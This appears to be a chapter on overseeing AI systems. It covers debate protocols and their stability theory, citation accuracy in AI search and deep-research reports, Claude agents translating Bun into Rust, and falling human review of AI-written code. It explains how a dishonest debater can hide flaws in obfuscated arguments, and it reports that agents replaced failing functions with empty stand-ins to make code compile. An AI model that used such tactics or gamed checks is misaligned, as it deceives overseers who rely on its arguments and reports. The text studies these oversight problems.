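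In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) compare other methods with "open consultancy", in which the AI system argues for the answer it chooses. They knew of no published test in which such an alternative had helped human judges more than open consultancy with a leading AI model of the time.

### Judges who already trust the system

The researchers ran two experiments in which people knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They chose questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, because few participants would know the answers. Each question had two possible answers.

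In the first experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that had answered three of the four correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with the model. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a very short debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but they had not improved significantly more. The participants who read the arguments did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, which is encouraging, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

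The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw an answer and explanation from the more capable GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Those who received no further help were right 74% of the time. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%.

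The spread of the scores is more informative than these averages. The standard deviation was 4 percentage points among people who saw only the AI's answer and 12 among the ten who worked without it. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to settle which approach is more accurate, but the difference in spread is what one would expect if most people who saw the AI's answer ended up agreeing with it. That would raise the scores of weaker researchers and lower those of stronger ones.

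Online research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Paying some participants $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong explanation usually contains many true statements, and someone who looks these up may feel that they have checked the conclusion. The research had some value, since participants' confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but it did not make participants more accurate than the AI.

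The experiment by Carro and colleagues, published in October 2026, used a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, which argued about ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The researchers recruited 507 people online, and about half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words to defend one of two statements.

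| What the judges received | Correct before | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, told which answer to defend | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| A debate, with judges' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but part of it may come from the unusually low starting point. Accuracy would also rise towards 50% if the debate only made confused people guess again. The percentages imply that this group had about 92 people, too few to rule out lucky guessing as the reason for the 57.6% score. But the judges who later held a discussion also improved after the debate, and about 61% of the two groups combined were right, so debate probably helped a little. The discussion added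 nothing, and weighted voting did best.

The judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. They were correct in 75% of the judgements they made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but these made up only 28% of all judgements.

When five AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered the same questions before any debate, without being told what to believe, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. A person who accepted one model's answers would have done much better than most judges did after reading a debate. Debate could still be useful, because it is meant for cases where nobody knows whether to trust the system. But the study compared debate with an adviser who was told which answer to defend, so it does not show whether debate can do better than open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses the answer.

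Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Stronger systems may also be harder to supervise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

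### Dividing a question into parts

If an argument is too long for one person to judge, many people could each judge a small piece of it, an idea known as factored cognition. Somebody divides a question into smaller questions and keeps dividing them until a person can answer each one without knowing about the rest. The answers are then combined into an answer to the original question.

A debate could let a person check a 1,000-step calculation, for instance, by judging one step instead of all 1,000. The calculation is correct if both halves are correct, and dividing it in half ten times leaves single steps. At each division, the honest debater points to the half that contains a mistake, and the debate continues there until one step remains for the person to judge.

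*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own calculation can be fairly short even when the full argument, written so that people could judge it, would be far too long for the system to produce. In that case, people can only look at a small part of the argument.

Dividing a question into smaller ones also has to be done well. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the 106 participants received a list of smaller questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a choice between two Lojban translations, the list suggested looking up the exact meanings of "klaku" and "krixa", the verbs for crying and screaming. Participants with a list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without one. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the result is better evidence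 about poor questions than about division in general.

A division can also leave something out, such as the discount on Sara's bill. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a rule that addresses this by letting the honest debater challenge the claim that the parts together support the answer, instead of having to challenge one of the parts.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A debate can follow a single path to the mistake only if the honest debater knows which part of the argument contains it. When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters on physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often prevent this by presenting a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

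The number that Cole factored in 1903, 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, is a good example because an 1876 proof had shown that it was not prime without revealing its factors. In a debate in 1900, a dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, about 12.15 billion. The debater could then divide the numbers between these limits into ten equal ranges and claim that none of them contains a factor.

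Nine of these claims are true. The only factor below the square root is 193,707,721, which is in the first range, but neither debater knows this. The honest debater knows that one claim must be false and can only guess which. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and the honest debater guesses again. After ten rounds, the range contains only one or two numbers, which the judge can test by division. The chance of reaching the factor this way is about one in ten billion. In almost every such debate, the judge tests a number, finds that it is not a factor, and sees nothing wrong with the dishonest argument.

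The judge can't just believe a debater who says an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. An honest debater in 1900 would rely on the proof from 1876, and the opponent could reply that the proof must contain an error nobody has found yet. Whether a long argument is sound or flawed, almost any step the judge checks will be correct.

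Barnes and Christiano use a similar example and doubt that it would fool a judge in practice. The honest debater could explain that showing a number is composite is much easier than factoring it, so failing to find a factor is little evidence that the number is prime. They consider their physics problems more serious, because the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. As far as they could tell, someone could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

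They also describe how a dishonest debater can argue for a wrong answer. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim with another chosen in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains enough false claims to support the wrong answer, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones they are.

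This evidence consists of examples, so it does not show how often the tactic works or whether AI debaters would use it. But because the tactic came up naturally in the experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training could lead debaters to use it in some settings.

Honest arguments can be just as hard to judge. In one comparison, Barnes and Christiano listed about 30 claims before they had written out half of an honest physics argument. The largest disagreement on any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% certainty, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. Small doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the whole argument, as in the simple model of a careful reader.

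They conclude that people can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough for a search to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. Many expert judgements probably meet neither condition, because they depend partly on experience that the expert can't turn into steps for a layperson to check.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a claim for the next round and can label the estimator's probability too high or too low. They repeat this until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if the label is right and loses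 if the label is wrong.

In the debate of 1900, the estimator knows that nine of the ten ranges contain no factor, so it gives each claim a probability of 90%. Suppose for simplicity that a person can check the next claim directly. The dishonest prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1. The tenth time, it is false and the prover loses 0.9. Its average gain is

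0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can gain only if it knows more than the estimator about where the factor is. The prover also receives a reward at the start for giving the answer the estimator considers likely. The estimator can work out that the number is not prime, so a prover that says it is prime gets almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps a dishonest prover's average payoff low, even if neither can solve the smaller problems. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but the theorem limits how much more.

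A dishonest estimator can spread doubt in the same way. If an honest argument has ten true claims, all necessary for its conclusion, the estimator can give each a probability of 90% and insist that exactly one is false, which would make the conclusion false. The honest prover gains 0.1 whichever claim it chooses, so it still does better than the dishonest prover. But with 1,000 necessary claims, the estimator can give each a probability of 99.9%, and the honest prover gains only 0.001.

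The method therefore depends on an assumption called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong. If an argument needs all ten of its claims, a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 10. With 1,000 necessary claims, ρ is 1,000.

Overlapping evidence is much more stable. If 80 of 120 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it, an opponent must discredit 20 of the 80 favourable studies to overturn that conclusion. Spread evenly, that is a 25% doubt about each favourable study. Here ρ is 4, and it stays 4 with ten times as many studies in the same proportions.

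The theorem guarantees an honest prover with a stable argument an average payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where d is the number of times the argument is divided. The 1,000-step calculation is halved 10 times, and both halves are necessary each time, so d is 10 and ρ is 2. The guarantee is then 1/2,048, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. Keeping a dishonest prover's payoff below this requires an estimator so precise that the theorem's limit on its computation grows by a factor of more than four million. Checking all 1,000 steps would be much easier. The protocol can save work on arguments from many pieces of overlapping evidence, but not on arguments in which every step is necessary.

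Each division also has to produce only a few parts, because the limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of parts. With ten parts, this factor is about a billion.

An honest prover can lose with a correct but unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, and they would rather reject both. They also assume that the honest prover can answer every smaller question in its argument and that people judge the final claims correctly. The second assumption is doubtful if those claims still require specialised knowledge, as the questions about law and Lojban did. The theorem shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and training might not produce one.

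The original proof mistakenly defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and the main theorem did not hold. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now co-authors of the paper, found the mistake. The July 2026 version corrects it, about a year after the paper first appeared.

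## Answers and research reports that cite their sources

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people spent about 20 minutes researching each question online before deciding whether to accept an AI system's answer. Citations could shorten that work by taking readers straight to the evidence. Answers to many factual questions have no reasoning steps to follow, so the work an AI system shows is mainly a list of sources. Google often places answers with citations, called AI Overviews, above its search results. "Deep research" systems run many searches and write long reports, some with more than a hundred links.

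### What a citation lets a reader check

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the AI Overview told the parent to keep the child awake. To check that advice, a reader needs to know whether the cited pages exist, support it and are reliable, and whether the answer left out evidence against it.

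Opening the links shows within seconds whether the pages exist. Finding the passage that supports a sentence takes longer, because the passage may be worded differently. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of mistakes in deep research reports, instructs annotators to search for paraphrases and to keep in mind that a sentence's citation may appear in an earlier sentence. In the head injury case, none of the cited pages told parents to keep the child awake, so the sentence fails this check. It could still be true, because a correct statement can be cited to the wrong page.

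Even if one of the pages had contained the advice, the reader would still need to know who wrote it, how old it is and whether it applies to this child. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an October 2026 article on health misinformation, says that citations often establish only that a source exists, and sometimes not even that. A system may also choose a page for reasons unrelated to its quality. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that three Chinese AI search services favoured their owners' websites. Doubao, for example, took 25.9% of its citations from sites belonging to its owner, ByteDance, about 13.5 times the baseline rate.

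Evidence that an answer omits is the hardest to check. Another page might say that a child can sleep after a minor bump, but the reader would have to search for it. The list of links also doesn't show everything the system read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages a system apparently visited from those it cited.

A rough estimate for a report with a hundred citations looks like this.

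| Check | Assumed time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The page exists | 10 seconds per citation | 17 minutes |
| It supports the sentence | 2 minutes per citation | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| It is reliable | 1 minute per citation | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| No important contrary evidence is missing | 20 minutes for each of 10 main claims | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The 20 minutes comes from the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, and the other times are guesses. Together the checks take more than eight and a half hours. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), trained annotators took about four minutes to assess a whole answer with citations, so a practised reader might be faster. But even if the second check took one minute instead of two, the total would be about seven hours. If people check only when it takes little effort, as the maze experiments suggested,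 few readers will do this.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu and colleagues defined two measures of how well an answer cites its sources. Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. The second cites a page that doesn't support it, and the third cites nothing. Recall is 1/3, because only the first sentence has full support. Precision is 2/3, because two of the three citations count. Those two each support part of the first sentence, and together they support all of it.

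An answer can score high on one measure and still be poorly cited. If it cited every web page after each sentence, it would have high recall but very low precision. If it had ten sentences and only one citation, which supported its sentence, it would have perfect precision but a recall of 10%. Neither measure assesses whether the sources are reliable or whether the answer omits contrary evidence. Liu and colleagues also warn that a statement with a supporting source isn't necessarily true.

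"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat on 1,450 queries in early 2023. Human annotators found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences that needed support (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). YouChat lowered the average recall, with only 11.1% compared with an average of 65% for the other three. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, partly because it often copied or closely paraphrased its sources, even when they had little to do with the question.

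### Later audits of cited answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built SourceCheckup, a program that splits medical answers into statements and uses GPT-4 to compare each statement with the cited pages. They tested five systems on 1,200 questions, and GPT-4 with web search did best. It cited at least one supporting source for 69% of its statements, but only 54% of its answers had support for every statement. The other four systems had no web access, and only 41% to 69% of their links worked.

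When the questions came from pages of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, the cited sources fully supported nearly 80% of the answers from GPT-4 with search. For questions from a Reddit medical forum, the figure was around 30%. People's own questions are often more open-ended than those a researcher derives from a reference page, so tests based on reference pages may overstate how often sources support the systems' answers.

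For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists judged about 3,000 answers to news questions without knowing which assistant had written them, according to the German broadcaster DW. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. It also reports significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

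Two audits of Google's AI Overviews in 2026 reached very different results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. They found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, conflicting with about 4% and not addressing another 7%. In September, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. If these count as unsupported, citation recall was about 40%.

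The difference probably comes more from the questions and the claim-checking software than from any change at Google. The health questions averaged 44 words and often needed complicated answers. Agnoli and colleagues also used a stricter checker, HallOumi, which accepted only 47.1% of the cited statements before they corrected for its errors. HallOumi's developer had used it in another evaluation of AI Overviews and found 67% support, still well below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found with a different checker.

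This makes it hard to tell how much cited answers have improved since 2023. The 89% is far above the averages that Liu and colleagues reported, but the 40% is below them. The news study is a better guide because it used the same criteria as a BBC study from February 2025, which found significant problems in more than half of answers. Eight months later, the news study found only a slight improvement.

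Answers with better citations were also not more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade each overview against criteria written by doctors. Accuracy had no measurable relationship with the share of statements that the sources supported, and overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. For 2,065 questions, doctors had named a specific wrong or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) also found that models that cited sources more often were not always more accurate. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. But the study covered only six models, too few to rule out a relationship.

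Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or write the answer first and then look for matching sources. A source found this way can still confirm a statement, but the reader can't assume the answer is based on it.

### Research reports with a hundred links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited web addresses work. They counted an address as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of the page. Some of these pages may once have existed without the archive saving them.

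One study examined two deep research systems from 2025. Google's, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave an average of 113 links per query. About 21 of these were dead (18.5%), including 15 (13.3%) that appeared to be invented, meaning they probably never worked. OpenAI's system gave an average of 41 links, of which about four were dead, including one or two that appeared to be invented. Together, the two systems had a higher rate of apparently invented links than eight ordinary models with web search (10.7% against 4.8%), but this was due to Google's system. OpenAI's rate was 3.5%, below the average for the ordinary models.

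Developers can largely fix this problem. Rao and colleagues let three models test their links with a tool and correct their answers. The share of dead links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and also fell below 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits or required payment. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% led to pages that existed.

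Checking that links work isn't enough, because a working link can lead to an irrelevant source. *BizSage* (2026) found only five invented references from a research agent called InternAgent-1.5, but about 40% of the agent's real references came from unrelated fields. The study compares its own system with rivals, so its figures need independent confirmation.

Citations can also get worse when a system revises its report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that 68% of the reports from one system, Sonar, contained no citations after the system had reflected on its first draft. OpenAI's deep research system lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations in revision. A reader who had checked the first draft would therefore have to check the revised report too.

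### What readers do with the sources

The best data on how often people ordinarily click through to sources come from the Pew Research Center, which recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source it cited. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

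The true rate of checking may be somewhat higher. The researchers recorded at most three sources per overview and counted only the next page a person visited. They also collected the overviews by revisiting the search pages in April, so some people may have seen a different version in March. Even so, people probably don't check habitually. Many people who search Google have no particular reason to doubt the answer, and the data don't show whether they check more carefully when a decision depends on it.

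In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how sources affect people's decisions. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them the answers of a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some of its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

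| What accompanied the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Confidence after a wrong answer (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Sources without an explanation helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what showing work should do. But people still accepted about two in three wrong answers, and they became more confident in their decisions on those questions. When Theta gave both sources and an explanation, as most real systems do, people accepted nearly as many wrong answers as when it gave neither.

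Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and people opened at least one in only 26% of the cases where sources were available. When they did, they spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes against 1.08). After Theta gave a wrong answer, people who opened a source still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely both to open sources and to answer correctly, so reading the source may explain only part of the gap.

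People could have spotted some of Theta's mistakes without opening any sources. One answer said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

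Citations may help people less in everyday use than they did in the experiment. There, every source was real and generally accurate, even when the answer was wrong, so opening one could reveal the mistake. Outside the experiment, a wrong answer may cite the page that the error came from. Kim and colleagues did not test false or irrelevant sources, but some participants said that links made an answer more credible. Agnoli and colleagues also cite a 2025 study which found that people trust AI answers more when the answers include citations. If people seldom open the links, a false or irrelevant citation may reassure them as much as an accurate one.

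The 2023 audit offers weak evidence of the same problem. Annotators gave higher usefulness ratings to the search engines with less precise citations, and the highest to YouChat, which had the worst citations on both measures. The audit covered only four search engines, which is too few to establish a pattern.

### Software that reads the sources

Readers may not need to open most links if software can compare each statement with the cited page. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority verdict of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs of statements and sources, about as often as the doctors agreed with one another (85% on average). Doctors also reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and agreed that 105 were unsupported. GPT-4 was about as accurate at checking statements written by Claude as at checking its own.

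HallOumi did less well, agreeing with human readers on 81 of 100 statements from the AI Overviews. Going by the published counts, it caught 30 of the 33 statements the readers considered unsupported, but also flagged 16 of the 67 they considered supported. At these rates, in a report with 100 cited statements, 10 of them unsupported, it would flag about 9 of the unsupported statements and 21 of the supported ones. A reader who checked only the flagged statements would examine about 30 instead of 100, and would probably miss one unsupported statement.

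That would save a lot of time, provided the reader examines the flagged statements. But three misses out of 33 is a small sample, so the real miss rate could be several times higher. The result also might not hold if developers trained their systems to satisfy the checker.

The checker also has to be able to read the cited page. Agnoli and colleagues could not reach a verdict on 10.9% of all statements because at least one cited page was unavailable and the others did not support the statement. A person with a subscription or library access might be able to check some of these.

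Software can only partly judge a page's reliability. Agnoli and colleagues used a program to check whether pages named a qualified author, gave dates and disclosed conflicts of interest. Its judgements matched those of human coders 84% of the time. But these features had little relationship with whether the overview was accurate. A page that names its author can still be out of date, or can be a good source for a different question.

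*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that deep research systems should link each key claim to the specific evidence for it and show where sources disagree. Linking to the exact passage would let both people and software check much more quickly whether a source supports a claim. But a system can show only the disagreements it has found. Checking whether it missed an important study requires another search, which may miss the study too.

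## Software and research produced by AI agents

One person could check a research report with a hundred citations in about a working day. In May 2026, AI agents supervised by one engineer wrote about a million lines of code in 11 days. They were rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how the agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

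The agents were copies of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that was not yet public. Sumner organised them into about 50 workflows. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote or repaired code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not independent.

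### How Sumner checked the new code

Sumner could not have read all the code. He would have had to read more than one line every second for 11 days without sleeping. Instead, he relied on the Rust compiler, AI reviewers, Bun's existing tests and his own reading of part of it.

The compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, checks every line but only for certain kinds of mistake. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors of various kinds, which the agents then fixed. Its guarantees are weaker in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the new code.

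The AI reviewers could look for other faults. They saw each change without the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they noticed that new code, which the compiler had accepted, released memory while another library was still using it.

Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system, more than 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Sumner merged the new code into Bun's main version only after every test had passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. He had reason to be careful, because when he had told the agents to make all the code compile, they replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins.

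Sumner also read the translation guide, watched the agents' output, checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences, and compared "a lot of the code" side by side with the original, though he doesn't say how much. Suppose he had picked 60 of the 1,448 files at random, read them perfectly and found no faults. He could then have been 95% confident that at most about 5% of the files, or about 70, were faulty. Very probably nobody had read most of the new code when he merged it.

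### Faults that appeared later

By July 8, less than eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but no longer did. He says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line of the original added a file to a list and checked that this had worked. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves this kind of check out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added there, although the version for developers worked correctly. A person comparing the two programs line by line could have missed this if they didn't know about that difference.

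Another fault would have been easier for a reader to spot. An agent had entered 64 where the original used 2,048, and had marked the value as temporary in a comment. The lower value cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit. Despite the comment, the fault got past the AI reviewers and the tests.

Nineteen regressions is a small number for a change of this size, but Sumner's count includes only the faults that somebody had noticed. He also says that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, and that it used 609 MB of memory in a test where the old one used 6,745 MB. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version since June 17, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed in July that it was running inside his own copy. This puts the new code under heavy use, though it probably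 doesn't exercise all of Bun's features. When Willison wrote, Bun's developers still offered the new version only as a preview.

The port was also unusually easy to check because the new program was supposed to do what the old one did. An agent writing a program from scratch has no earlier version to follow. But the old program was an imperfect specification, since the agents also copied its mistakes. One crash came from an error in the Zig code, and the wrong value of 64 had made that error much easier to trigger.

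### A company where AI wrote most of the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the main version.

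The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading because early users of AI were already unusually productive.

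Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. In the main estimate, AI accounts for a smaller increase, to about 1.46 times the earlier level. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. By the end of the study period, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
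|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

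A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have checked it and found nothing wrong. People also gave AI-written code some scrutiny. AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

Studies of open-source software also have mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in a large group of AI projects, a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Among developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50% before such tools were in use, and it later fell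 below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people and AI together were closed without an explicit review. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code.

### Why a steady revert rate proves little

The share of the company's pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. If AI had made the code much worse, developers might have had to undo more changes, so He and colleagues reasonably take the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also say that they can't rule out some loss of quality, and there are several ways it could have gone unnoticed.

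Developers can revert a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, so the revert rate can stay the same while faults become more common. If 2% of changes contain a serious fault and developers notice and revert half of these, the revert rate is 1%. If 4% contain a serious fault but developers notice and revert only a quarter of these, because fewer people know the code, the rate is still 1%. These numbers are invented, but the share of changes that people reviewed did fall at this company.

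Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimated that as developers used more AI, bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. The researchers had no records linking a fix to the change that caused the problem, so the extra fixes may have dealt with old bugs. In the two weeks after merging AI-authored work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. But this comparison would miss bugs that a colleague fixed or that came to light months later.

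The figures for individual developers are even less informative, because they measure how often a developer's own pull requests are reverts, which is weak evidence of how often colleagues have to undo that developer's work.

The merge rate is also weak evidence. The share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%, so the rate was less steady than the researchers' phrase "essentially flat" suggests. And if reviewers become more lenient, the rate can stay high while quality declines.

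Some problems may appear only when somebody has to change the code again. Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in a study discussed by He and colleagues, found that AI assistants weakened developers' understanding of their code. In a controlled experiment, Borg and colleagues (2026) found no sign that code written with AI was harder for other developers to build on. Both results can be true, because code can be clear enough for a newcomer to work on even if its original author never understood it well.

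### What passing a test shows

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For a program that adds up shopping bills, a test might enter Sara's four apples and two oranges and expect $14. A program that ignores discounts or always prints 14 would pass. A second test with a discount would catch either fault, if someone thought to write it. Passing tests shows only that a program gave the expected results in the cases tested, whereas a machine-checked proof can cover every case in its specification.

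Tests can also reject correct programs, as happened in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks from open-source projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and the change must then pass tests the model hasn't seen. Three engineers had screened each task before it was included. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set.

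In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests required features that the description didn't include. One description covered only one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests checked for repairs to three.

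The audit could reveal little about the opposite problem, tests that accept wrong solutions. OpenAI chose tasks for the audit that its model often failed, and a model would rarely fail a task whose tests accept almost anything.

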